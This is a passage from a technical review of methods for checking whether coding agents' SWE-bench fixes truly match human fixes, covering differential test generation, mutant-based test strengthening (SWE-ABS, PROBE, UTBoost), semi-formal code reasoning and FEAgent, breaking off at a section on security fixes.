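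A more likely reason is that CoverUp is never given the model fix. It writes tests for the code with the human fix in place and tries to run as many lines as possible, but a test can run every line of the SymPy check without supplying an imaginary coordinate. PatchDiff used the same language model but gave it both patches and told it to find a difference. PatchDiff's advantage is real, but it would probably be smaller in a comparison with working tools. RGT also used generators that aim for coverage, and it exposed most of the overfitting patches in its Java collection.

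### Differences that PatchDiff misses

Two fixes may still behave differently even if PatchDiff finds no test that separates them. The full rerun of developer tests gives a rough idea of how much PatchDiff overlooks. The rerun caught 68 wrong fixes, so for each of these a developer's test already separated the two fixes. PatchDiff found a divergence in 45 of them and missed the other 23. If it missed a third of divergences everywhere, about 390 of the 877 fixes would diverge, rather than the 260 it found. That estimate assumes that fixes caught by developer tests are as easy to separate as the rest, which nobody has checked.

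PatchDiff can miss some differences because of how it chooses which functions to target. In a framework as large as Django, dozens of functions may lead to the same piece of low-level code, and PatchDiff tries only the ten nearest, so it misses any difference that shows up only through a more distant function. PatchDiff also relies on existing tests to find the chain of calls that leads to a change. If a model fix alters a function that no developer test reaches, there is no chain to follow, so PatchDiff never targets the change, and the developers' own tests don't check it either.

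A test can separate two correct fixes if it passes a function an input the function was never meant to handle. Wang and colleagues found two such tests in their hand-checked sample. McKeeman's team could check its random programs against the C standard, and it discarded any whose result the standard doesn't define, such as a program that shifts a number by more bits than the number contains. Python functions seldom have such a specification. Targeting functions that developers already test reduces this risk because the existing tests give the model examples of normal arguments, but PatchDiff doesn't check that an input is valid.

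### Tools from 2026

DiffTestGen, which shares an author (Pradel) with PatchDiff, addresses two of these weaknesses. It compares a project before and after a pull request, so its results don't measure how often model fixes diverge from human ones, but the task of writing a test that exposes a small change is much the same.

DiffTestGen can reach changed code without an existing test to guide it. If a pull request changes a private function, DiffTestGen traces the function's callers back through the source until it reaches functions that users may call. It keeps the shortest path from each of these functions to the changed one and gives the model up to five paths, with the documentation for each starting function. It rejects generated tests that call private functions directly. After each round, it labels the changed lines that no test has reached and has the model try again. It stops when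 every changed line has run or a round doesn't improve the result.

Hu and colleagues measured what each part contributes on 439 pull requests from four Python projects, starting from an earlier tool of Pradel's called Testora:

| Version | Tests generated | Pull requests with a difference exposed | Changed lines reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testora | 14,129 | 251 | 77.1% |
| Testora, more tests | 66,948 | 277 | 80.7% |
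| Testora plus coverage feedback | 14,988 | 261 | 80.7% |
| Testora plus routes to the changed code | 14,120 | 330 | 85.8% |
| DiffTestGen (both additions) | 15,055 | 350 | 92.7% |

Generating almost five times as many tests exposed differences in 26 more pull requests, while telling the model how to reach the changed code exposed them in 79 more. One pull request to the machine-learning library Keras changed a single line, and every test Testora wrote for it crashed because it didn't load the function correctly. DiffTestGen avoided the crash by supplying the correct import line. The full tool cost about four cents and took about 16 minutes per pull request.

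The number of differences found also depends on the model. On a separate set of 34 pull requests, DiffTestGen exposed differences in 21 with GPT-4o-mini, the model PatchDiff used, and in 28 with the newer GPT-5 mini. PatchDiff would very likely find more than 260 divergences if someone ran it again with a newer model.

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) uses a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a tool called FEAgent. FEAgent predicts where two programs will behave differently, generates inputs that should show the difference, and runs them to check the prediction, since even a strong model can be wrong when it only reads the code. The paper's evaluation includes passing fixes from SWE-bench Verified, which makes it the closest successor to PatchDiff.

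Other tools create inputs without asking a model to compare the patches. *DIFUZZI* (2026) uses differential fuzzing, which runs two programs on many automatically generated inputs and needs no existing tests. The same team had earlier used this approach on code that language models had reorganised, where the behaviour was supposed to stay the same, and found differences that the existing tests had missed. They propose using it on bug fixes as well.

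*TestGRAD* (2026) does not use a human fix. It takes candidate patches from several agents and revises the test suite until at least one test passes for some candidates and fails for others. A separate agent then uses that result to choose a patch. This is useful for a bug that no person has fixed yet, but, as in McKeeman's compiler testing, the test shows only that the candidates disagree, and something else has to establish which of them is right.

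Even when a human fix is available, a test that separates one pair of patches may misclassify others. It might check for an incidental detail of one fix and reject a correct fix that lacks it. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures this by running generated tests on many patches for the same issue. Its 619 tasks come with 82,579 patches besides the human fixes, some labelled correct and some incorrect. Wu and colleagues report that the best set-up in the main experiment produced tests that failed on the buggy code and passed with the human fix on 59.3% of tasks. The tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.2% of tasks. This standard is strict, since a single misjudged patch fails the whole task. The labels also come from each benchmark's official tests, so a wrong patch that passes those tests is labelled correct, and a generated test that rejects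 it is scored as wrong.

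## Using deliberately wrong fixes to strengthen tests

PatchDiff looks for a test that distinguishes a particular model fix from the human fix, so it can start only after a model has submitted a fix. A benchmark also needs tests that catch wrong fixes nobody has submitted yet, and one way to get them is to make wrong fixes on purpose. A tool alters the human fix to produce a wrong version, called a mutant. If the mutant passes every existing test, it is a surviving mutant, and the tool writes a new test that the human fix passes and the mutant fails. The new test may also reject real patches that contain a similar mistake.

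The idea comes from mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s. A traditional mutation tool makes many tiny changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and counts how many cause a test to fail. A language model can make changes that look more like a programmer's mistaken attempt at a fix.

### Code that no test reaches and results that no test checks

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a tool called PROBE to make mutants for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On 385 of the tasks (77%), at least one mutant survived the original tests. Some survived because no test ran the altered code. For example, the human fix in django-11276 changes the output of `escape`, a function that makes text safe to put on a web page. The fix also updates `urlize`, which has to undo that escaping before it turns web addresses into links. The developers' test checks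 only `escape`, so a mutant with a broken `urlize` passes.

Other mutants survive even though a test runs the altered code. Django's `Paginator` splits a long list into pages, and the fix for django-9296 lets a program loop over the pages as `Page` objects. The test converts the results to a list and compares the contents, so three mutants that return raw data instead of `Page` objects also pass.

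Li and colleagues examined 77 of the affected tasks by hand. In 15, the tests did not run a code path that the human fix had changed. In 43, they used too few kinds of input, in 13 their assertions were too weak, and in 6 they ran in an unrealistically clean environment. These categories overlap somewhat, since a test with too few inputs may also fail to run a branch of the code. Even so, measuring which lines the tests run would probably have missed most of these gaps.

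### How SWE-ABS builds its tests

SWE-ABS, the tool that Yu and colleagues used to expose the numeric-password problem in django-10973, has one stage for code that the tests don't reach and another for results that they don't check. GPT-5 writes both the tests and the mutants, which are the deliberately wrong fixes.

The model first receives the issue, the human fix and the pull request's tests, and writes a new test file covering as many unusual cases as it can. If a test fails with the human fix, the model is told to adjust the input or the expected output until the test passes. The expected results therefore come from whatever the human fix does, including choices that nobody required.

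The model then rereads the tests and loosens any that require details specific to the human fix, such as exact error messages or an ordering that the issue doesn't ask for. In astropy-13033, a task from an astronomy library, one generated test required an error message to match a whole sentence. The revised test requires the message to contain "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of two columns. A fix that explained the problem clearly in other words would still fail.

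Next, SWE-ABS uses program slicing to find the lines connected with the fix. From each changed line, it traces back to the lines that set the values used there and forward to the lines that use the result. In django-10973, for example, this would link the line that sets `PGPASSWORD` to the one that reads the password and the one that starts `psql`. The search stays within the function or class that the fix changed, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the project. SWE-ABS then checks which of the connected lines the tests run and has the model write more tests to reach the rest.

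The second stage begins with the mutants, at most two per task. The model has to write a patch that is related to the issue, behaves wrongly and still passes the pull request's tests. It must first explain why the patch is wrong and why the tests won't notice. Astropy-14365 concerns QDP files, which hold astronomical data and mark a missing value with the word "NO". The format ignores the difference between capital and small letters, but Astropy didn't. The human fix converts each value to capitals before comparing it:

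```python
if v.upper() == "NO":
```

The mutant accepts only two spellings:

```python
if v == "NO" or v == "no":
```

The developers' tests use exactly those two spellings, so the mutant survives, though it would mishandle a file containing "No".

The model doesn't always make the change it describes. For matplotlib-20826, it described a mutant that would break the grid lines on a chart, but its patch differed from the human fix only in lacking a comment. A majority vote of three models therefore decides whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the human fix. On a sample of 100 mutants, the verdicts on equivalence matched human verdicts 98% of the time.

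SWE-ABS discards the irrelevant mutants and runs the others against the tests from the first stage. If *M* is the set of relevant mutants and *T* is the test suite, two subsets of *M* show what is wrong with *T*:

- False rejections = {*p* ∈ *M* : *p* is equivalent to the human fix, and *p* fails *T*}
- False acceptances = {*p* ∈ *M* : *p* is not equivalent to the human fix, and *p* passes *T*}

For each false rejection, the model loosens the tests that the mutant failed. For each false acceptance, it writes a test that the mutant fails and the human fix passes. The final suite is (*T* \ *S*) ∪ *S′* ∪ *N*, where *S* contains the tests that were too strict, *S′* their loosened versions and *N* the new tests.

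These definitions treat equivalence to the human fix as correctness, which makes over-strict tests hard to find. A patch that behaves exactly like the human fix can fail a test only if the test is flaky or checks something besides behaviour, such as the name of an internal function. A correct patch that behaves differently in a way that doesn't matter is not equivalent, so if it passes, SWE-ABS will try to write a test that rejects it. The vote on relevance gives some protection, because the judges' instructions rule out changes to a parameter whose value the issue doesn't specify, but Yu and colleagues still had to correct the added tests on 53 tasks by hand.

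### What the new tests rejected

Yu and colleagues ran the corrected tests on 11,041 passing fixes from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed. At least one fix that had previously passed now failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. Excluding the 53 tasks that needed correction by hand, 1,683 fixes failed across 206 tasks.

The agents' scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro took first place with 65.4%, and Sonar's agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from eighth to second.

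To compare the old and new rankings, Yu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of agents and *d* is how many places each one moved. The paper's main results give 0.82 and its appendix gives 0.79. The published rank changes for the 30 agents have a Σ*d*² of 752, which gives 0.83. So 0.82 is probably the right figure, and the small difference comes from ties.

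All 30 agents changed places, but only 8.4 points, or 42 tasks, had separated first place from thirtieth, so a few rejected fixes could move an agent a long way. The same tests barely reordered another leaderboard, where 29 models all used a bare command line and scored between 8% and 74.4%. No model moved more than three places, and the correlation was 0.99. The old tests were good enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to rank those with similar scores.

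Yu and colleagues also tried SWE-ABS on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that includes JavaScript, TypeScript and Go as well as Python. It strengthened the tests for 97 of them (64.7%), and scores fell by 16.46 points on average. This suggests that harder tasks don't come with better tests. The rate was higher than on Verified, but that doesn't prove Pro has weaker tests, because the Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, while the 500 Verified tasks include some that no agent had passed. The rate varied by language, from 49 of 65 Python tasks to 2 of 11 TypeScript tasks.

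### How much the mutants contributed

| Tests used | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial generated tests | 190 | 10.34 |
| With coverage-guided tests | 198 | 11.30 |
| With mutant-guided tests as well | 251 | 14.56 |

For about three quarters of the strengthened tasks, a capable model that could see the human fix and was told to test unusual cases was enough, without mutants. Adding tests for unreached lines strengthened only eight more tasks, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that skipped paths explain a minority of the gaps.

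The mutation stage strengthened another 53 tasks. Some of these might have been strengthened without mutants, because the stage also gives the model more chances to write tests, and the experiment did not test the same number of extra chances without mutants. The choice of model seems to matter less. On a random sample of 50 tasks, SWE-ABS strengthened 31 with GPT-5 and 31 with the open-weight GLM-4.7, although scores fell further with GPT-5 (19.4 points against 15.9).

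### Comparison with UTBoost and PROBE

UTBoost, the work behind the repaired test parsers, also adds tests but does not use mutants. GPT-4o chooses the files, functions and lines where new tests belong, then writes dozens of candidates. UTBoost runs them on the human fix and on passing fixes from agents, and two researchers review any task where the results differ. In seaborn-3010, for example, a curve-fitting function must handle missing data. The original test removes values from both *x* and *y*, but UTBoost's test removes one only from *x*, and a fix by an IBM agent then stops with an error. Using this method, Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests and rejected 92 of the 584 passing fixes for those tasks.

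The SWE-ABS paper credits UTBoost with strengthening only 10 tasks, and so claims a 25-fold improvement. The two counts for UTBoost differ because they cover different agents. The 26 tasks come from agents of 2024, and the 10 from the stronger agents of 2025, which may no longer make the mistakes that UTBoost's tests catch. Li and colleagues ran UTBoost again with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and got much larger effects. The table shows how many points five agents lost under each set of tests:

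| Agent | Reported score | UTBoost, in Yu and colleagues | UTBoost, rerun by Li and colleagues | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 1.2 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 15.6 |
| EPAM + Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 14.6 |

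UTBoost lowered these agents' scores by about three times as many points in the rerun, so the age of its tests probably explains much of the 25-fold gap. SWE-ABS still rejects far more, about twice as much as PROBE.

PROBE filters tests more strictly. It makes mutants with GPT-5-mini and with 32 fixed rules, such as replacing a condition with `False`. A new test must pass with the human fix and fail with at least one surviving mutant. It must also pass on rewritten copies of the human fix that behave the same but have, for instance, different variable names or a different kind of loop. A model then screens out tests that seem tied to the human fix's implementation. These last two checks removed 302 of 1,316 candidates, leaving 1,014 tests covering 211 tasks.

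SWE-ABS may reject more fixes than PROBE because its tests are more thorough or because they are too strict. Most of its effect comes from its broad initial tests, which PROBE lacks, and it uses a larger model. Li and colleagues examined 66 of the fixes that PROBE's tests rejected and judged them invalid, though they mention one ambiguous case. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of SWE-ABS's rejections by type of error, but had no category for correct fixes that were wrongly rejected. The 19.8% is therefore better read as a rejection rate than as the share of fixes that are wrong.

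### Rejecting wrong fixes without rejecting correct ones

*SWEPatchTest*, which grades generated tests on agents' real patches instead of mutants, shows how easily a demanding test suite can become too strict. A set-up using GPT-5.6-sol had the best result, sorting every sampled patch correctly on 9.2% of tasks. On average, its tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted just 50.20% of the correct ones. Tests from Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74.12% of the wrong patches and accepted 76.47% of the correct ones, a balance that may be more useful to someone choosing among an agent's candidate fixes.

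In one task, the Caddy web server failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test passes with the human fix, but it rejects a correct patch because it also checks for an error when the setting is empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require. It also accepts a patch labelled wrong because, unlike the official tests, it doesn't check the order of the addresses. The issue doesn't mention order, so that label may be wrong.

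*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) returns to mutants and uses them to grade tests that models write from bug reports. A model alters the human fix with one of five operators:

- a plain alteration with no set pattern ("vanilla")
- symptom suppression, which hides the visible sign of the bug
- an incomplete fix
- an input-specific shortcut, which handles particular inputs only
- behaviour substitution, which replaces the required behaviour with something else

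In sympy-21612, for example, SymPy left out the brackets around some denominators when it printed a formula, which changed the formula's meaning. The human fix corrects the check that decides when to add brackets. A wrong fix simplifies the formula first, so the faulty check never receives the pattern it mishandles. Both fixes pass a test that only requires the output to differ from the original wrong output, but the wrong fix fails a test that requires the exact correct output for two formulas.

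The study measures a test's laxity as the share of mutants that pass it but fail the developers' test. It divides the tests that accept the human fix into a rigorous half and a lax half. An agent running GPT-5-mini solved 75.8% of tasks when it had a rigorous test, up from 67.3% without one. A lax test made no difference (69.5% either way), and a test that rejected the human fix lowered the rate from 44.5% to 40.9%.

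These figures partly reflect how the study defines rigour. It uses the developers' tests to decide both which generated tests count as rigorous and which of the agent's fixes count as solutions, so a rigorous test gives the agent a better idea of what the developers' tests check. The gain doesn't show that the extra fixes would also work on inputs that the developers never tested.

The same approach can help with bugs that nobody has fixed yet. The paper's repair tool, CoHarden, has the agent write a test and a fix, makes mutants of that fix, and uses the mutants that still pass the test to tighten it over several rounds. With GPT-5-mini, it solved 69.4% of a 433-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.4% for the same agent writing a test and a fix without those rounds. With Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78.7% and 70.8%.

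### Do artificial wrong fixes resemble real ones?

A mutant can be useful without copying a real mistake, as long as it leads to a test that catches one. In django-11276, PROBE's mutant rewrote part of `urlize`, while TRAE's real fix didn't update the function. The test written to reject the mutant also rejected TRAE's fix. PROBE's tests are made without using any agent's patches, yet they rejected 329 of the roughly 3,850 passing fixes from ten leading agents.

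Broader studies of mutation testing have mixed findings. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) found that mutants written by language models are more closely coupled to real bugs than mutants made by older methods, so tests that catch these mutants are more likely to catch the bugs too. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists limited similarity to real bugs among the weaknesses of existing model-written mutants. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examined test suites written by 11 models and found that the share of mutants a suite catches can indicate how well it will catch real bugs introduced later, provided the code it was written for is free of bugs. When tests are strengthened for a benchmark, that condition holds only if the human fix is correct.

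Li and colleagues' comparison with UTBoost gives a reason for doubt. UTBoost's tests rejected 129 fixes from the same ten agents. PROBE's tests rejected only 14 of those, or 11%, which is hardly more than the 8.5% they rejected among all passing fixes. Either mutants lead to tests that catch different mistakes from the ones UTBoost finds, or many of UTBoost's rejections were unfair. Li and colleagues checked a sample of PROBE's rejections by hand but report no such check for UTBoost's, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

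Mutants are also likely to miss some kinds of error. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* acknowledges that its mutants are limited by the model's idea of a plausible wrong fix. In SWE-ABS, the model has to explain why each mutant is wrong, so it can produce only mistakes it understands. An agent that submits a wrong fix usually hasn't noticed the mistake, and a model with the same misunderstanding would be unlikely to create that mistake on purpose.

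Mutants also stay close to the human fix, because PROBE keeps only those that change the same files and make no edits in additional places. A real model fix may take a different approach and break something that the human fix didn't change, as CodeStory's did in django-13279 when it wrote its own session encoder. Small changes to the human fix are unlikely to produce an error like that.

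## Comparing fixes by reading the code without running it

All the methods so far run both fixes, so they need a working copy of the project. Setting one up can be slow, because an old version of a project often needs old versions of Python and its libraries. The delay matters most when a company trains a coding model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from a verdict on each attempt. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, the paper behind FEAgent, also describes cases where nobody can run the program because it depends on a system that is obsolete, unavailable or unsafe. A method that only reads the code avoids these problems, but it has to predict what running the code would show.

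### Similar text, different behaviour

Comparing the text of the two patches takes the least computation. A training project called SWE-RL did this with difflib, a standard Python module, and used the similarity score as the model's reward. The score is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of characters that match and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts, so identical texts score 1.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested how well this score predicts whether a patch is right, using 200 patches that live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had written for SWE-bench Verified. Half of the patches passed the benchmark's tests. They counted a patch as equivalent to the human fix if its score was above a threshold. The best threshold, 0.4, classified 73% of the patches correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose this threshold after trying several on the same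 200 patches, so one chosen in advance would probably do worse.

For example, the human fix for django-10973 sets the password with `subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)`, and TRAE's fix uses `env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd`. The two lines score 0.76, far above the threshold, although they behave differently when the password is a number. They would score 0.91 if both used the name `env`, so the different variable names, which have no effect on behaviour, lower the score more than the missing `str()` does.

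Patches can also look very different but behave identically. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, describe a patch for a Java charting library that replaces an `if` condition with `false`, so the block beneath it never runs. Deleting the block has the same effect. On one measure of similarity to the buggy code, the first version scored 0.83 and the second 0.34.

Repair researchers had used similarity measures on the assumption that correct patches change less of the code than wrong ones. The assumption held for older collections of patches. Yang and colleagues then added 1,988 patches from PraPR, a tool that tries every edit in a large set of simple ones. On a sample in which half the patches were correct, three similarity measures picked out 44% to 49% of the correct ones, which is no better than chance.

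### Classifiers trained on labelled patches

Another approach is to train a classifier on patches that people have labelled as correct or overfitting. *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) uses such a classifier after a first stage that runs the project's existing tests to infer invariants, which are properties that held on every run, such as "this counter is higher after the call than before it". The first stage rejects a patch if the patched program lacks an invariant that the buggy and human-fixed programs share, or keeps one that the human fix removed. If neither rule applies, the second stage analyses the code. CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code, turns the buggy, patched and human-fixed versions into lists of numbers, and the classifier uses the distances between them to estimate how likely the patch is to be wrong.

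On 139 patches for Java bugs, Invalidator caught 86 of the 109 overfitting patches and wrongly rejected 3 of the 30 correct ones, an accuracy of 81%. The code-reading stage alone was 73% accurate with the human fix and 46% accurate without it. Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because rejecting every patch would have been 78% accurate. A better measure is how often the classifier ranks a random overfitting patch as more suspicious than a random correct one. The code-reading stage did so 89% of the time with the human fix and 83% without it, so the human fix helped less than the accuracy figures suggest.

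ComPass, a 2026 tool from Zhang and colleagues, takes only the buggy and patched code as input. They first trained BERT, an older language model, to produce similar representations for pairs of snippets that do the same thing in different ways, such as a `for` loop and the matching `while` loop. They then trained a classifier on 2,274 labelled patches for Defects4J bugs, and it reached 88.35% accuracy.

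That figure may be largely due to how they built the collection. Developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches, while repair tools wrote all 1,105 overfitting ones. A classifier that accepted every developer's patch and rejected every tool's patch would score 91% without assessing correctness. When Zhang and colleagues tested ComPass on projects that weren't in its training data, accuracy fell to between about 76% and 81%. ComPass accepted one overfitting patch that added a check for a missing value, although the check could never run because an earlier line already handled missing values.

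An older classifier, ODS, which uses 202 hand-designed features, did much worse on unfamiliar patches. Yang and colleagues found that it recognised 73% of the correct patches in an older collection but only 30% of those from PraPR, even though both sets were for bugs in the same version of Defects4J. It also rejected more than 40% of the developers' own fixes. Wu and colleagues conclude that a checker tuned on small edits should be tested again before anyone uses it on patches from coding agents, which may change several files.

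### Semi-formal reasoning

Many verifiers trained for coding agents also judge a patch without looking at the rest of the project. *Dockerless* (2026) describes a newer one that explores the project's files before judging a patch. Ugare and Chandra, who work at Meta, did something similar with an agent running an existing model, changing only its instructions. The agent can search and read the project and run small scripts to check how Python itself behaves, but it can't run the project's code or look at its version history.

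With standard instructions, the agent explains its thinking however it likes and answers yes or no. For what Ugare and Chandra call semi-formal reasoning, it has to fill in a template:

1. **Definition.** Two patches are equivalent if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test has the same result with both.
2. **Premises.** The agent states what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. **Test traces.** For each fail-to-pass test, and any other test that the patches might affect differently, the agent predicts the result under each patch and follows the code to justify the prediction.
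4. **Counterexample.** If the agent thinks the patches differ, it names a test that passes with one and fails with the other. Otherwise it explains why no such test exists.
5. **Conclusion.** The agent applies the definition to the predicted results.

The structure resembles a mathematical proof, but the steps are in ordinary language and no program checks them. The agent can still get a step wrong, though it is harder for it to skip one.

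### A name that hides another: django-13670

Django can print the year of a date as two digits, and in django-13670 this went wrong for years before 1000. Ugare and Chandra compared two patches for it. The first has this line:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

The second has this one:

```python
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

The first patch seems to pad the year 476 to `0476` and keep the last two digits. The second takes the remainder after dividing by 100. Both should give `76`, and the agent concluded that the patches were equivalent when given standard instructions.

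The two patches would be equivalent if `format` were Python's built-in function. With the template, the agent looked up `format` and found that the file defines its own function with that name. Python looks for a name in the current function first, then in the rest of the file, then among its built-in functions, so the first patch calls Django's `format`. That function expects a date and treats `"04d"` as a date format, in which `d` stands for the day of the month. When it tries to read the day from the number 476, the program stops with an error. The same error would occur with any year, so the patch breaks two-digit years for every date.

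The agent's counterexample was the test `test_year_before_1000`, which fails with the first patch and passes with the second, so anyone who could run the tests would have caught this mistake without the agent.

### How often the agent predicted the test results

Ugare and Chandra first tried the method on 170 pairs of patches that different agents had written for the same bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They made the set hard by including pairs that looked alike but had different test results, along with pairs in which both patches passed. With Claude Opus 4.5, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% and the average number of agent steps from about 10 to 28.

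The published percentages imply that 100 of the pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. With the template, the agent correctly judged 93 of the equivalent pairs, up from 78, and 58 of the non-equivalent pairs, up from 55. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. The agent still missed 12 of the 70 real differences, and a miss like this could let a wrong patch through.

For the second experiment, they compared the 200 patches from the difflib test with the human fixes:

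| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the issue and the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One answer, with the changed files included | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent with standard instructions | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Letting Opus explore the project made little difference unless it also had the template. The 93% accuracy was measured on a set of patches, half of which failed the benchmark's tests. This agent passes about 77% of tasks on the full benchmark, so the accuracy there would depend on how the 14 errors were split between passing and failing patches, which Ugare and Chandra don't report.

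They found three main causes for the errors that remained:

- The agent assumed what a function did without following the code all the way through.
- It guessed what a library function did from its name, because the library's source code wasn't available.
- It noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that no test would be affected.

More reasoning doesn't always help with the first of these. In a separate experiment on questions about code, the agent traced five functions and found a case that seemed to need a check. It missed that later code already handled the case, so it gave a confident but wrong answer.

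### Equivalent only as far as the tests go

In both experiments, an answer counts as right if it matches the test results. The two fixes for django-10973 pass the same tests, so "equivalent" would count as right. An agent that noticed the problem with numeric passwords and answered "different" would be marked wrong. The template's instructions also limit the agent to edge cases that existing tests cover.

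Ugare and Chandra chose this definition because no general procedure can decide true equivalence, while test results give a clear answer to check against. It suits their goal of replacing test runs during training with something that uses fewer resources. (They count steps rather than time or money, so how much it would save is unclear.) But the experiments can't show whether semi-formal reasoning finds errors that the tests miss. A model trained on these verdicts would learn from the gaps in the tests as well as the agent's mistakes.

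### How FEAgent predicts a difference

FEAgent compares what the programs do, whether or not a test checks it. Each comparison starts with a set *D* of valid inputs and a list of the behaviour that counts. Two programs *P* and *Q* are equivalent if

*O*(*P*(*x*)) = *O*(*Q*(*x*)) for every *x* in *D*

where *O*(*P*(*x*)) is what a caller can observe when *P* runs on *x*. This includes the result, any error, any change to files, databases or the caller's own data, and whether the program finishes. The user also has to state any assumptions about outside services and set a time limit. All of this has to be settled in advance, so that nobody can explain a difference away by redefining the task.

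FEAgent then works through six steps:

1. It builds a graph of each program. The nodes are things like functions, variables and statements, and the links record which function calls which, which branch leads where, and where each value comes from. If it can't tell what a call refers to, it marks the call as unresolved.
2. It matches up the corresponding parts of the two graphs and draws up questions to settle, such as whether both programs raise the same error when asked to divide by zero.
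3. A model tries to answer these questions by making limited searches of the graphs. It has to cite the code behind each claim, and FEAgent discards claims without such evidence.
4. A model proposes inputs aimed at the branches that are still unresolved, including empty lists and values on either side of a limit.
5. Two separate model calls each receive one program and the same input, and predict step by step what that program will do. Neither sees the other program or the other prediction. A model that sees both programs may assume that they agree and adjust its account of each to fit.
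6. Ordinary code compares the two predictions and applies fixed rules to reach a verdict.

FEAgent applies the rules in order. If it couldn't build or match the graphs, the verdict is "unclear". If a valid input produces a stable difference that doesn't depend on an unknown fact about the environment, the verdict is "inequivalent". If the evidence conflicts or the predictions keep changing, the verdict is "unclear". The verdict is "equivalent" only if FEAgent has covered every required question, found no contradiction and reached a set level of confidence. In all other cases, the verdict is "unclear". No model can overrule these rules, but the two predictions can still contain the same mistake, especially since the same model makes both.

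### A difference that the return value hides: django-11066

Django keeps a record of each type of data that a site stores, and caches copies of these records to avoid looking them up every time. When a developer renames a type, a function called `_rename` updates the record and then clears the cache. A site can have several databases, each with a short name, and the main one is called `default`.

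With the human fix, `_rename` calls `clear_cache()`, which clears everything, while the model fix has it call `clear_cache(using='default')`, which clears only the copies for the main database. The function returns `None` in both cases, so a test that checked only the return value would not detect the difference.

The difference also appears only on some inputs. If the record doesn't exist, or the database rejects the change, `_rename` never reaches the line that clears the cache. FEAgent's graph linked that line to the conditions for reaching it, which showed that exposing the difference required a record that exists and saves successfully.

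### Checking the predictions by running the code

FEAgent's developers tested it on 331 bug fixes that had passed all the tests for their SWE-bench Verified tasks. An agent called mini-SWE-agent had written these patches using GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. FEAgent flagged 109 of them (32.9%) as inequivalent to the human fix. The developers then used its reasoning to construct an input for each flagged patch, and ran both the patch and the human fix on that input.

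The runs confirmed a difference for 94 of the 109 flagged patches and were inconclusive for one. They did not reproduce a difference for the other 14, because other code cancelled out the change, the program could never reach it, or it had no visible effect. The 94 patches with confirmed differences make up 28.4% of the passing patches, close to the 29.6% that PatchDiff found by generating and running tests. The two studies used patches from different agents, so the match may be a coincidence, and in both, deciding which differences are errors takes further work.

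FEAgent also did well on most of 1,200 pairs of short Python programs from EquiBench, a benchmark that labels each pair as equivalent or not. It disagreed with 230 labels, and running the programs showed that 216 of those labels were wrong. In one pair labelled equivalent, both programs add up the first *n* decimal digits of a fraction. For the first 16 digits of 10/3, the program that does exact long division gives 48, the sum of sixteen threes. The other gives 50 because it uses Python's ordinary decimal arithmetic, which rounds the last digit to 5. On the 400 pairs whose programs differed only in variable names or similar details, FEAgent disagreed with five labels and was wrong each time.

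Only the final runs distinguished the 94 confirmed differences from the 14 that didn't reproduce, so anyone who uses FEAgent on a program that can't run has no way to tell which reported differences are real. The developers also haven't tested FEAgent with individual parts removed, so it isn't known how much the graphs or the separate predictions contribute.

The developers didn't run the 222 patches that FEAgent left unflagged, and they don't report how many of these it judged "equivalent" and how many "unclear". Some of the 222 may also behave differently from the human fix, so the true share of divergent patches could be higher than 28.4%.

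## Comparing security fixes

When a C or C++ program has a security hole, testers often have an input that crashes it. These languages let a program read or write memory outside the space reserved for it, and an attacker can sometimes use such a mistake to take control of the program. Developers look for these mistakes by fuzzing, or running the program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. They usually build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when it uses memory it shouldn't.

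Automatic checks of a fix usually test whether the patched program builds and no longer crashes on the input that originally crashed it. Many evaluations also run the project's own tests. But a fix can stop a crash without repairing the bug.

### How a bad fix stops a crash

This invented program looks up the number of days in a month. Another part of the program has already checked that `month` is between 1 and 12.

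```c
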